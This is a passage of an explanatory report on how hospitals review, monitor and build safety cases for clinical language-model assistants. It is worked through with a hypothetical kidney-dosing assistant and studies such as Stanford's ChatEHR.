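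These figures are far below the 58% of harmful recommendations that the Kenyan clinicians at least partly adopted, although the measures differ too much for a direct comparison. The pathologists probably resisted partly because they could examine the tissue itself. They also received a classification to compare with the tissue, and a classification may be less persuasive than a page of fluent reasoning.

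*Stuck on Suggestions* also tested time pressure, which did not make automation bias more frequent, although the number of cases was small. But when pathologists followed a wrong suggestion, they seemed to move further towards it if they were short of time.

### When errors become rare

A better model produces fewer harmful outputs, but it also gives reviewers fewer reasons to stay alert. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect: people searching for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears. In the following invented example, reviewers miss 10% of harmful outputs when one output in ten is harmful, and 40% when one in a hundred is:

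| Per 1,000 outputs | Old model | Model with a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 10 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 90 | 6 |
| Missed | 10 | 4 |
| Residual risk | 1% | 0.4% |

The new model makes a tenth as many errors, but the residual risk falls only 2.5-fold, to 0.4%, because reviewers miss a larger share of them. If reviewers had still missed only 10%, the residual risk would have fallen to 0.1%. A hospital that measured its reviewers' performance with the old model and assumed it would be the same with the new one would therefore underestimate the residual risk by a factor of four.

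The patients are still better off. Residual risk is h × m, where h is the share of outputs that are harmful and m is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer misses. It falls as long as h shrinks by a larger factor than m grows. A smaller improvement in the model could increase the residual risk, for example from 1% to 1.25% if h fell only from 10% to 5% while m rose from 10% to 25%.

The reviewer also catches far fewer harmful outputs per hour. At a minute per output, finding each one took about 11 minutes of reading with the old model and takes 167 minutes with the new one. A hospital under financial pressure will be tempted to shorten the review, and clinicians may shorten it without anyone deciding to. A good gate has the same side effect as a better model, because it removes many of the errors that would have kept the reviewer alert.

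It is unknown how steeply vigilance falls among clinicians who review language-model outputs. The experiments provide little evidence on this because they made errors common. In the Pakistani trial, physicians given flawed recommendations saw an error in half of their cases, so results from such a trial may overstate how well reviewers catch errors that occur in one case in a hundred.

### Safeguard or scapegoat

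Many researchers nevertheless treat the clinician as the main safeguard. In 2024, a team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported that 7.1% of AI-drafted replies to patients could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could have been fatal. According to TechTarget, the team concluded that clinicians must review such drafts before they are sent. The error rates are now out of date, but the conclusion remains common. Moëll and Sand Aronsson want mandatory verification of clinical outputs, and the cardiologists who found the plant-care error write that clinicians remain fully responsible for what they sign.

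Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, make the same demand based on 256 poisoning cases at a Chinese hospital. Reviewers found potential for permanent harm or worse in 3.1% of the records written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 2% of those by GPT-5.1 and 0.8% of those by physicians. The paper reports this difference as significant (P = 0.02), but a standard chi-squared test on the published counts of 8, 5 and 2 gives a P value of about 0.16. The difference in omissions, which averaged about 1.5 per record for the models and 0.7 for the physicians, is more convincing. Omissions are also the errors that a reviewing physician would find hardest to spot, and the study did not test whether physicians would catch them.

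There are good reasons to keep the clinician in this role. She can examine the patient, and she may know things that no record contains, like the doctor at Saint-Luc who knew that the "hallucinated" palliative care plan was real. Clinicians also seem to filter drafts to some extent. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 0.27 errors in the drafted replies that clinicians at Stanford used and 0.69 in those they did not, although subtle omissions made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used. The size of the difference is uncertain because an automated checker labelled the errors, and its detailed labels matched a physician's only half the time in a test on 100 messages.

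Critics object that this arrangement makes clinicians take the blame for failures they cannot detect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the responsibility when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Zhang and colleagues add that physicians keep full liability when they use AI, while malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving it. They base this on two articles from 2024, and liability and coverage surely vary between countries and policies.

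In the kidney example, disciplining the doctor would barely reduce the danger to the next patient if four in ten of her colleagues would have signed the same order. An investigator might call her careless because she signed the wrong order when she could have opened that morning's result in the record. But the hospital gave her the assistant so that she wouldn't have to look up the result, and nothing on the screen gave her reason to doubt the assistant.

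The critics' argument is strongest for failures like this one, where the decisive evidence is missing from the screen. It is weaker when the evidence is beside the output and the clinician had time to read it. Somebody has to be responsible for using advice, and a doctor who signs notes without opening them can't reasonably blame the software. A fair division would hold clinicians responsible for errors that most of them catch under normal working conditions, and leave the rest to the manufacturer and the hospital. To apply that rule, someone has to measure what clinicians catch. (In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the basis of a recommendation independently also helps to determine whether some software counts as a medical device.)

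### Making review more reliable

Source links are the most common remedy, but the study by Chanda and colleagues shows that they can lead physicians away from correct answers as well as toward them. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted the model's answer in 77% of cases if they thought a cited source supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When the model was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did.

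The last two groups are small, and the support was not randomly assigned. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the source. Still, the result is consistent with earlier research. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. For the kidney assistant, a link to the source would open a genuine laboratory report with the value 92. It would be better for the screen to show the newest result directly from the laboratory, regardless of which result the model had used.

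Another remedy is to have clinicians record their own decision before they see the advice. This would work well in the kidney example, because the doctor would have to look up the filtration rate, see that it was 28 and notice that the assistant's dose did not fit. It would also take the full three minutes, so it makes sense only for decisions where a second opinion is worth more than the time.

The experimental evidence for having clinicians decide before they see the AI's analysis is mixed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse among 70 American clinicians who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unaided clinicians scored 75%. On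 the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 percentage points higher.

This is roughly what one would expect when the AI is usually right, since its average score was at least as high as either group's. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show whether deciding first protects clinicians against bad advice. Among clinicians who decided first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis. The physicians in the dermatology study had also all recorded an answer first, yet they gave up a third of their correct answers when the model disagreed.

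In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who decided first pasted their answers into the prompt, and the AI's output tended to match them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48% of the time when the prompt included them, and 3% when it did not. Software that asks for the clinician's decision first should therefore store it without sending it to the model.

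Warnings can direct the reviewer's attention to doubtful outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, using six cases, three of which had planted errors. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and half also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. Physicians shown this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

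This is the best evidence for any of these remedies, although the trial does not show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. Models may also recognise errors planted by researchers more easily than errors made by another model, because models often make the same mistakes. For the kidney dose, the doctor would see a green light because all three models would have received the old result.

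Hospitals could also plant errors in routine work to measure how many their reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If one real output in a hundred is harmful and the hospital adds four outputs with planted errors for every hundred real ones, reviewers will see an error about once in 21 outputs. This may also keep them more alert, but none of the clinical trials described here tested that effect in routine work.

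Seeding errors can endanger patients. A doctor may sign a seeded dose, so the software has to cancel it before it reaches the pharmacy, and that step can fail. Using fictitious patients is safer, but staff may recognise them. The results will also be imprecise until reviewers have seen many seeded errors. If they miss 8 of the first 20, their true miss rate for seeded errors could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Real errors may also be harder to spot than seeded ones.

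With selective double review, a second person checks only the riskiest outputs. Jerry and colleagues propose rules of this kind for medication instructions. Their software would require human review if, for example, a drafted dose contradicted the patient's medication data or a safety warning was missing. They built the system but report no study of its users, so the argument for selective double review relies on a calculation. With the better model in the table, the first reviewer misses four harmful outputs per 1,000. If the riskiest 100 outputs contain two of those four and a second reviewer catches 60% of harmful outputs, 2.8 remain. The second reviewer would catch 1.2 harmful outputs in 100 reviews, or 12 per 1,000, which is twice the first reviewer's rate of six per 1,000.

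A second reviewer may do worse if she knows that a colleague has already approved the output. She also needs different evidence from the first reviewer, so a dose that depends on kidney function should go to a pharmacist who checks the test results in the laboratory's own system.

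## Monitoring and change after deployment

Suppose the hospital has repaired the kidney assistant. It now takes results directly from the laboratory's system, a gate confirms that each result is the newest, and pharmacists have found no harmful output in a new round of tests. This is good evidence, but only about that configuration in the month it was tested.

Safety evidence no longer applies when, for example, the developer replaces the model or the laboratory renames a code. A new clinical formula can also make the evidence out of date. In 2021, a US task force recommended a new formula for estimating the kidneys' filtration rate, which can give a different result from the same blood sample. A patient close to a dosing threshold could cross it without any change in her kidneys.

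The mix of users also changes after deployment. The pilot at Saint-Luc involved only senior physicians, but the hospital later opened the assistant to nurses and students. Requests for possible diagnoses made up a quarter of conversations in the pilot. In routine use, Griot and colleagues classified only 11% of conversations as clinical decision support, a similar category. Note writing rose from 15% to 21%, so a test weighted towards the pilot's tasks would have been out of date within months.

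### Judging a change

Repeating every test after every change would be so slow that people would start making changes without telling anyone. It is more practical to ask which premise of the original evidence the change could break, and to repeat the tests that supported it:

| Change | What it could break | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The configuration; also the format and speed of answers | Clinical test questions, parsing and timing tests, the gate's threshold |
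| Edited prompt | The configuration | Clinical test questions, including those the edit should not affect |
| Upgraded record system | Inputs and delivery | The fictitious-patient test, from laboratory to screen; write-back |
| New laboratory code, unit or formula | Inputs | The fictitious-patient test for each affected result; doses near a threshold |
| Revised clinical guideline | The answers that the test counts as correct | New reference answers from pharmacists, then the affected questions |
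| New group of users or new task | How readers use the output | Review of that group's outputs; a measurement of the errors they catch |

A change to a dosing guideline is easy to miss because the inputs, configuration, delivery and readers may all stay the same. A test written for the old guideline will then mark the wrong dose as correct.

Some changes arrive without notice, so a hospital can send a fixed set of questions through the system every night and investigate if the answers change. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues periodically retrieve some test patients' records again and compare them with the original data to detect failed retrieval or changes in how staff document care. This check could miss a new laboratory code that applies only to new results, because the test patients' existing results would keep the old code. Entering a new result for a fictitious patient would reveal the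 problem.

The hospital can also set a date when the evidence expires. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses for systems whose performance nobody can monitor, so that a licence lapses unless someone validates the system again. It also calls for a plan to remove a system safely if it starts failing or its supplier goes out of business.

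### Running the new version silently

A fixed test can't contain everything that happens on a ward. Before adopting a new model, a rewritten prompt or a new retrieval method, the hospital should therefore run the new version alongside the old one on the same real questions, showing doctors only the old version's answers. If the old version is known to be dangerous, the hospital should switch it off rather than keep it in use for the comparison.

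For the kidney assistant, reviewers need to read only the cases where the two versions recommend different doses, because identical doses cannot explain a difference in safety. If 3% of the old version's doses and 6% of the new version's are harmful, and the new version repeats two-thirds of the old one's errors, about 430 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running them through a second version would cost about $70 at Stanford's average of $0.16 per query. Summaries take far more work because two versions will almost never use the same words, and reviewers also have to look separately for errors that both versions make.

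A hospital needs a live trial to see how doctors respond to a new model's answers. At Saint-Luc, the team tests a new model on medical exam questions and internal tasks, then gives it to a group of clinicians known as champions, who use it in real care for a fixed period. The hospital releases the model to everyone or rejects it, depending on their feedback. Champions are probably more interested in the tool than their colleagues are, so their trial may reveal awkward answers without showing what a hurried doctor would overlook.

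Before the hospital releases a new version, it should decide which errors would make it roll back to the old one. A single answer based on another patient's record should be enough. For more common errors, the hospital should set a threshold. If 3% of the old version's outputs were harmful, reviewers should expect six harmful outputs in the first 200 from a new version that is no worse. If the hospital rolls back at twelve, it would do so unnecessarily about 2% of the time. However, it would roll back a version with twice the old error rate only about half the time, so reviewers have to keep sampling after the first 200.

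A hospital can roll back to an old version of a model only if that version is still available. Saint-Luc runs its models on its own server and can keep them, but if a hospital rents a model, the developer may withdraw it. An emergency replacement needs its own safety evidence. Rolling back also does not correct the new version's errors in notes that doctors have already signed, and staff will need the log to find those errors.

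### How many outputs to review

After release, the simplest way to detect deterioration is to review a random sample of outputs in one period and compare it with a sample from another. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates of harmful outputs before and after. For a test at the 5% level (a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed) with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size), the number needed in each period is approximately

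n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)².

For a rise from 3% to 6%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0855/0.0009, or about 750 outputs in each period. Smaller rises and rarer harms need far more:

| Rate before | Rate after | Outputs to review in each period | Hours, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 240 | 20 |
| 3% | 6% | 750 | 62 |
| 3% | 4% | 5,300 | 440 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,800 | 650 |
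| 0.03% | 0.06% | 78,000 | 6,500 |

The kidney assistant answers 50,000 questions a year, which is too few to provide the reviews required in the last row, even if pharmacists read every answer. Reviewers' mistakes also increase the number of reviews needed. If reviewers recognise only 60% of harmful outputs, a rise from 3% to 6% looks like a rise from 1.8% to 3.6%, and each period needs about 1,270 reviews.

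The speed of review matters as much as the sample size. A pharmacist who reviews 50 outputs a week needs 15 weeks to reach 750, and in that time the assistant would answer about 14,400 questions and produce some 430 more harmful outputs than before the change. The hospital would use the same hours better by reviewing every output in the first week after a change and few in later weeks, at least for changes it knows about.

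*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats monitoring as a series of statistical tests and describes the shortage of labelled outputs as an open problem. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. With twelve independent tests a year at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. A hospital should therefore use a stricter level or check an alarm with a second sample before it withdraws a useful tool.

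### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford's ChatEHR is one of the best-described attempts to monitor a clinical language model in routine use. Shah and colleagues built the system they report on, and they also argue that hospitals should build such systems themselves.

ChatEHR followed SecureGPT, a web application in which staff had to copy text from the patient record and paste it into a chat window. ChatEHR retrieves the record itself, mostly through FHIR. A router selects a model based on prompt length. If the prompt is too long for the model, the router splits it and processes the pieces in parallel. According to Stanford HAI, every request goes through one gateway that also handles logging, so the team does not depend on each model supplier for logs.

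If software routes patient records by length, a long record may go to a different model or be split into pieces that are processed separately before the results are combined. If the kidney result is in one piece and the antibiotic is in another, the system could miss the connection between them. Monitoring should therefore track error rates separately for each route, because an average dominated by short records could hide a problem among the sickest patients.

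One of ChatEHR's two main uses is automations, in which the model performs one task on many records, using a fixed prompt and a fixed selection of data. Stanford had seven in routine use, including ones that screen for surgical infections and for patients who might benefit from hospice care. For each new automation, clinicians label a set of test cases, and the team reruns these cases whenever the developer updates or retires the model. The software also logs delays, errors and the number of records processed.

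Among the automations' suggestions that clinicians gave feedback on, they agreed with 81% of those for hospice care and 77.9% of those for joint care by surgeons and hospital physicians. According to the team's web page, Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, the hospice automation screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients. But feedback on the suggested patients can't identify any eligible patients the automation missed among the other 560 or more.

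The second use is an open chat with one patient's record. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers on 9 September 2025, after a training video that told users to verify answers. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and the system recorded 23,000 sessions. The 23,000 figure probably counts answers, because a more detailed count for the same period gives 16,427 conversations with 23,633 answers. Shah and colleagues call all 1,075 routine users, but about 729 had used the chat for more than two weeks, and roughly 100 used it on a given day.

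The team had used MedHELM, a collection of 37 benchmarks organised around 121 medical tasks, to help choose its models. But benchmarks cover only the tasks their designers thought of, and chat users can ask anything. When the team grouped the users' questions by topic, it found 849 kinds of task, and only ten of the 20 most common matched one in MedHELM. This sorting was rough, since two clinicians agreed with the software's choice of medical task only 73.5% of the time on average.

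Users also choose which types of data and which dates to load before asking a question. Two doctors can therefore ask the same model the same question about the same patient and get different answers, each faithful to the data that doctor loaded. A benchmark that uses a fixed extract from the record does not test how this choice affects the answers.

### Estimating errors in the summaries

Summaries were the most common request, so the team estimated how often they contained unsupported claims. It sampled 10% of conversations, which included 719 summaries. Software cut each summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters. For each piece of the summary, it found up to 200 pieces of the record closest to it in meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether those pieces supported every relevant fact.

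The method distinguishes hallucinations from inaccuracies, which are claims that contradict the source. The team had applied it to an earlier month as well:

| | July 2025, before the wide release | September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

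The rates stayed about the same as the tool spread to many more users, which is mildly reassuring, but they are still high. At 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, the summaries from the whole period would have contained more than 16,000. Manual review found that typical errors concerned the order of events, numerical values such as laboratory results, who had done what, and the general aim of the care plan. Some of these could hurt a patient and others are trivial. The judge was instructed to grade the possible harm, but Shah and colleagues do not report the grades.

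They also give no accuracy figure for the judge. Gao, Balu and colleagues at Duke checked a similar judge, based on GPT-4.1, against the charts of five patients. Their paper, *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, reports that the judge marked 17 of 187 claims as unsupported, but 11 of these were supported. All 170 claims that it passed were correct. If the same share of the Stanford judge's flags were wrong, the true figure would be about 0.8 unsupported claims per summary instead of 2.33. A check of a different judge on five patients is too little evidence to correct Stanford's figure, but it is a good reason to doubt it.

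The estimate could also understate the danger, because the method checks only what a summary states and does not count omissions. Some of the real errors at Duke, much like the kidney failure, were claims based on old information that newer notes contradicted, but the judge could catch them only because the newer notes were in the chart.

According to Shah Lab, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026. The published error rates cover the first 12 weeks after the wide release, so a hospital that wants to rely on them would need to know which models and prompts have changed since then.

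### Monitoring abilities across tasks

A hospital that uses a model for dozens of tasks cannot review 750 outputs for each one. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they share, such as summarising, translating or extracting data.

Developers trained older medical AI, such as a sepsis predictor, on one task and one population, so they could expect it to get worse as the patients changed. Kellogg and colleagues argue that the same steady decline can't be assumed for a general language model, which was not trained for any particular hospital task or population. Its performance may still vary with the prompt, the setting and the age of its knowledge. Since one model performs many tasks, a weakness in summarising could affect every task that involves summarising.

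In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to write hospital-course summaries, consultation notes and discharge instructions. Each task produces a few reports of missing information, too few to show a pattern. When staff combine the reports, they find that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and one change to the software fixes the problem in all three tasks.

Combining outputs from different tasks can make an increase in harmful outputs easier to detect. If reviewers check 250 outputs from each of three tasks per period and the harmful rate doubles from 3% to 6% in all three, a test on one task has about a 37% chance of detecting the increase. Combining the 750 outputs raises this chance to 80%.

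But pooling makes a fault harder to detect when it affects only one clinic's integration layer. Suppose a parsing error doubles the rate for discharge instructions only. The pooled rate then rises from 3% to 4%, and the chance of detecting the increase is about 18%, half what it would be if reviewers looked at that task alone. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a similar risk for patients, where stable overall accuracy can hide poor results for some ethnic groups.

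Kellogg and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They advise hospitals to check whether a failure comes from the model or the surrounding architecture, because architectural failures may not occur in other uses. They also want separate oversight for very high-risk uses. The kidney assistant would need separate oversight of its retrieval, parsing and delivery, even if pooled results could show whether the model had become worse at following dosing rules.

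Pooling review results across hospitals could help them monitor the rarest harms. Kellogg and colleagues suggest a shared "monitoring commons" in which institutions that use the same models would keep standard logs without exchanging patient data. Ten hospitals could together review 78,000 outputs much sooner than one could alone, but their results can be combined only if their reviewers count harm in the same way.

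### What each signal can detect

Hospitals also collect data that cost less than expert review. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) asks when the data that a deployed system generates as a by-product can support claims about its quality. The answer differs by signal:

| Signal | Can detect | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to drafts | A sudden change in format, length or usefulness | Errors that readers overlook; a fall in edits may mean better drafts or less reading |
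| Ratings | Obvious faults, slow answers, missing types of data | Plausible errors; problems among users who never rate |
| Random expert review | The rate of harmful outputs, including omissions if reviewers read the record | Rare harms; sudden faults between samples |
| Automated judge | Changes in unsupported claims across thousands of outputs | Many omissions; errors in the data it shares with the assistant |
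| Incident reports | Rare, serious or unexpected failures | Anything nobody noticed or reported; rates |

Users at Saint-Luc rated a much smaller share of the assistant's answers once it was part of routine work. In the pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the hospital-wide release, users gave 190 ratings in five months, which was under 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues think the volunteers in the pilot were unusually engaged and knew they were being observed. They conclude that ratings alone are not enough and suggest random sampling and automated checks.

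The decline in rating could also mislead anyone who tracks complaints. Negative ratings fell from 2.7% of all answers in the pilot to about 0.5% in routine use because people rated a smaller share of answers. Among rated answers, the negative share rose slightly, from 47% to 53%. These figures don't show whether the assistant got better, got worse or stayed the same.

An automated judge can cover far more outputs than a pharmacist can. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others, like the gate in the earlier example. If the harmful rate doubles from 3% to 6%, the share of flagged outputs rises from 7.25% to 9.5%. Detecting this increase takes about 2,400 outputs in each period. The kidney assistant produces that many in two and a half weeks, whereas the pharmacist reviewing 50 outputs a week needed 15 weeks to detect the change.

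More flags do not prove more harm, since longer notes or an update to the judge could also increase the number of flags. The hospital should keep the judge's version fixed and have people review some of its flags. Kellogg and colleagues recommend this two-tier arrangement, with periodic human checks of the judge. Those checks should include outputs that the judge passed, as with a gate.

Shah and colleagues also suggest monitoring how often users open the source documents. If they do so less often while the answers stay the same, the hospital may be losing its human check even though every measure of output quality looks stable.

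### Incident reports

Some failures are so rare that a single hospital will see one case or none, but reports from many hospitals can reveal a pattern. ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety organisation, has run a free and confidential reporting network for medical technology since 1972. On 25 August 2026, it announced an expansion of the network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. Its experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and issue public warnings about serious hazards. According to ECRI, no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

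ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the year before the survey, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

These percentages are shares of respondents, not of outputs or patients. Nine percent of 124 is about 11 people, and even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 15%. ECRI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the respondents, and people who had seen an error may have been more willing to answer. The survey also covered more than language models, and it recorded what people believed without independently checking it. The 35% who were unsure may be the most useful result, because many of them have jobs in which they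 should hear about such errors.

Incident reports don't show how often the tools are used, so counting them doesn't give a failure rate. If ECRI receives twice as many next year, the tools may have become more dangerous, more hospitals may be using them, or more people may have heard of the network. A single report can still lead to a repair if it includes the configuration. If it gave the date of the kidney result, for example, other hospitals could check their own databases the same day.

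## Safety cases for the whole system

The hospital now has the pharmacists' test results for the kidney assistant, the gate's error rates, notes from an outage drill and regular samples of outputs. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting doctors use the assistant. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

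As Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted them after their own disasters. Detailed rules tend to fall behind the technology, so regulators set goals instead and left operators to show how they would meet them. The NHS already requires safety cases for clinical software.

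### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the assistant's dosing advice does not add unacceptable risk in this hospital". The context specifies the drug, the patients, the configuration and how much risk is unacceptable. The argument gives the reasons why a set of smaller claims, taken together, makes the main claim true. Evidence supports the smallest claims directly. Assumptions are statements accepted without proof, for example that the laboratory's analyser is accurate.

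The argument in a safety case has to explain what the evidence shows about the risk to patients. A test report can be part of that evidence, but it gives only the results of the tests. It might show that 3,000 questions produced no harmful output without explaining what that means for a patient on the ward. A certificate records that an outside body found that the product met a standard on a certain date, probably without examining the hospital's own database. A completed checklist shows that staff carried out certain steps.

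Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare this to aerospace, where aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because test aircraft did not crash. They criticise recent safety cases for the most advanced AI models because these concentrate on the moment of release. A team that starts the safety case before building the kidney assistant will ask for a live laboratory connection, but if it starts a week before launch, it will be tempted to justify using an overnight copy of the laboratory data.

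Authors can write a safety case as ordinary text or draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed. A rectangle contains a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram below it contains the strategy for splitting the claim into smaller ones, such as "argue over each part of the system". Circles at the bottom contain the evidence. Arrows with solid heads link each claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads link it to its context and assumptions. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing such drawings automatically, uses a hollow diamond to mark a claim or strategy that is not fully developed. A branch without evidence at the end is much easier to spot than a missing paragraph in a long report, although the drawing alone doesn't prove any of the claims.

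### Part of a safety case for the kidney assistant

The following safety case fragment is for the repaired assistant and uses invented targets. The top claim is that the assistant's dosing advice does not add unacceptable risk in this hospital. The context limits this claim to the first dose of one antibiotic for adults who are not on dialysis.

The safety case also needs to define "unacceptable". *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests deriving the definition from an existing system, existing standards or the views of the people concerned. The hospital could require that wrong doses reach patients no more often than before it introduced the assistant, and that urgent doses take no longer. It would then have to measure both before switching the assistant on.

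| Sub-claim | Supporting evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: every dose rests on the newest filtration rate from the laboratory | Fictitious-patient tests at different hours; an audit of real uses | One dose based on an older result |
| Model: with the right data, fewer than 1 dose in 1,000 is harmful | 3,000 clean test questions on the configuration in use | A cluster of harmful doses near a dosing threshold |
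| Gate: no dose appears if a newer result exists or the laboratory's system does not answer | Planted old results; simulated connection failures | The gate releases a dose after the connection times out |
| Display: the doctor sees the dose, the filtration rate and its time before signing | Screen logs; observation of doctors on each type of device | On ward tablets, the time is below the edge of the screen |
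| Fallback: doctors can quickly work out an urgent dose without the assistant | Timed drills, by day and at night | A doctor waits half an hour for an answer that never comes |
| Oversight: doctors catch at least half of the wrong doses on the screen | Seeded errors in fictitious patients, at a normal workload | Doctors on night shifts miss nearly all of them |
| Change: doctors use only tested configurations | Logged versions compared with test records; nightly test questions | The log contains a model version that nobody tested |

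The hospital should fill in the last column before it runs the tests, because people who have just seen a bad result easily find reasons to discount it. A defeated sub-claim need not end the project, but the top claim loses part of its support until the problem is fixed. For example, if tablets hide the time of the result, the manufacturer can move the time to where it is visible, or the hospital can restrict the assistant to desktop computers.

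The oversight claim is probably the hardest to support, because a few seeded errors give imprecise results. Until the hospital has enough results, an accurate diagram would have a hollow diamond under this claim to mark it as undeveloped, and the rest of the argument could not rely on it.

If the data and the gate use the same connection to the laboratory, one fault in that connection can defeat both, even though they look like separate protections in the table. The safety case should therefore include the connection's reliability as a separate claim that supports both branches.

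The safety case also needs a reason to believe that its seven sub-claims cover every important hazard. The failure analysis found that nobody was responsible for reconsidering the dose when a patient's kidney function changed during treatment. None of the sub-claims covers this, so the safety case's stated context is limited to the first dose. The hospital has to state the assumption that someone else checks later doses, and find out whether anyone does.

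Aftab divided a similar claim by hazard in a safety case for a prototype that calculates insulin doses for diabetes in pregnancy, with one branch for a wrong dose and another for a missing dose. Dividing the claim by hazard makes the argument easier to compare with the hazard list, while dividing it by parts makes the work easier to assign. The prototype rejects implausible values and asks the user to confirm its interpretation of the input. It could still mistake one plausible value for another with high confidence, and it had no mechanism for managing that uncertainty, so Aftab left the claim about this risk undeveloped. The safety case does not justify giving the prototype to patients, but it shows later engineers what is missing.

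### A part from each party

No single organisation knows enough to write the whole case. In a modular safety case, the model developer, the manufacturer and the deployer each write a part and state what they assume about the others:

| Party | Claims | Assumes | Who must check the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A named version follows a supplied dosing table, with a stated error rate | The prompt contains the table and correct patient data | Manufacturer |
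| Manufacturer | The product shows a dose only if it rests on the newest result | The laboratory's interface reports new results within a minute | Deployer |
| Deployer | Doctors on its wards use the product as intended and can work without it | The manufacturer announces every change in advance | Deployer, through the contract and its own tests |

A modular safety case doesn't always have to be replaced when one part of the system changes. Aftab chose a modular structure for a deployed agent partly because its machine-learning components can be retrained or replaced separately. This works only if the new component still meets the assumptions that the other parts depend on. A new model that follows the dosing table as well as the old one but takes ten seconds longer to answer could invalidate the manufacturer's claims about the display.

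The arrangement is weaker when a developer won't disclose changes to the model, because the manufacturer then has test results for one version and no proof that patients are getting that version. Running test questions every night helps somewhat. If a new version changes the dose in 1% of cases, 100 independent questions have a 63% chance of including at least one changed dose, and 300 have a 95% chance. The manufacturer would also have to distinguish such changes from the model's ordinary variation. A contract for a fixed version, or a copy of the model on the manufacturer's own server, would be better evidence of which version patients are getting.

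Secret test data cause a different problem. If the developer reports 99% accuracy on clinical questions but keeps the questions secret, the manufacturer can't tell whether any of them involved failing kidneys, or whether the wrong answers were overdoses. The figure may help the manufacturer choose which models to try, but it barely supports the dosing claim, so the manufacturer has to write its own questions.

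The manufacturer can also make the safety case depend less on the model. Hawkins and colleagues note that conventional components can reduce what the manufacturer has to prove about the machine-learning component. For example, ordinary code could calculate the dose from the hospital's table and the laboratory's newest result, and block any answer that differs. An unannounced model change might then cause more blocked answers but few additional wrong doses. With this code in place, the manufacturer might not need a language model to choose the dose. If the manufacturer can neither verify the model nor guard against its errors in this way, the claim remains unsupported, and the hospital shouldn't use the product for dosing.

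### How the main methods treat the surrounding system

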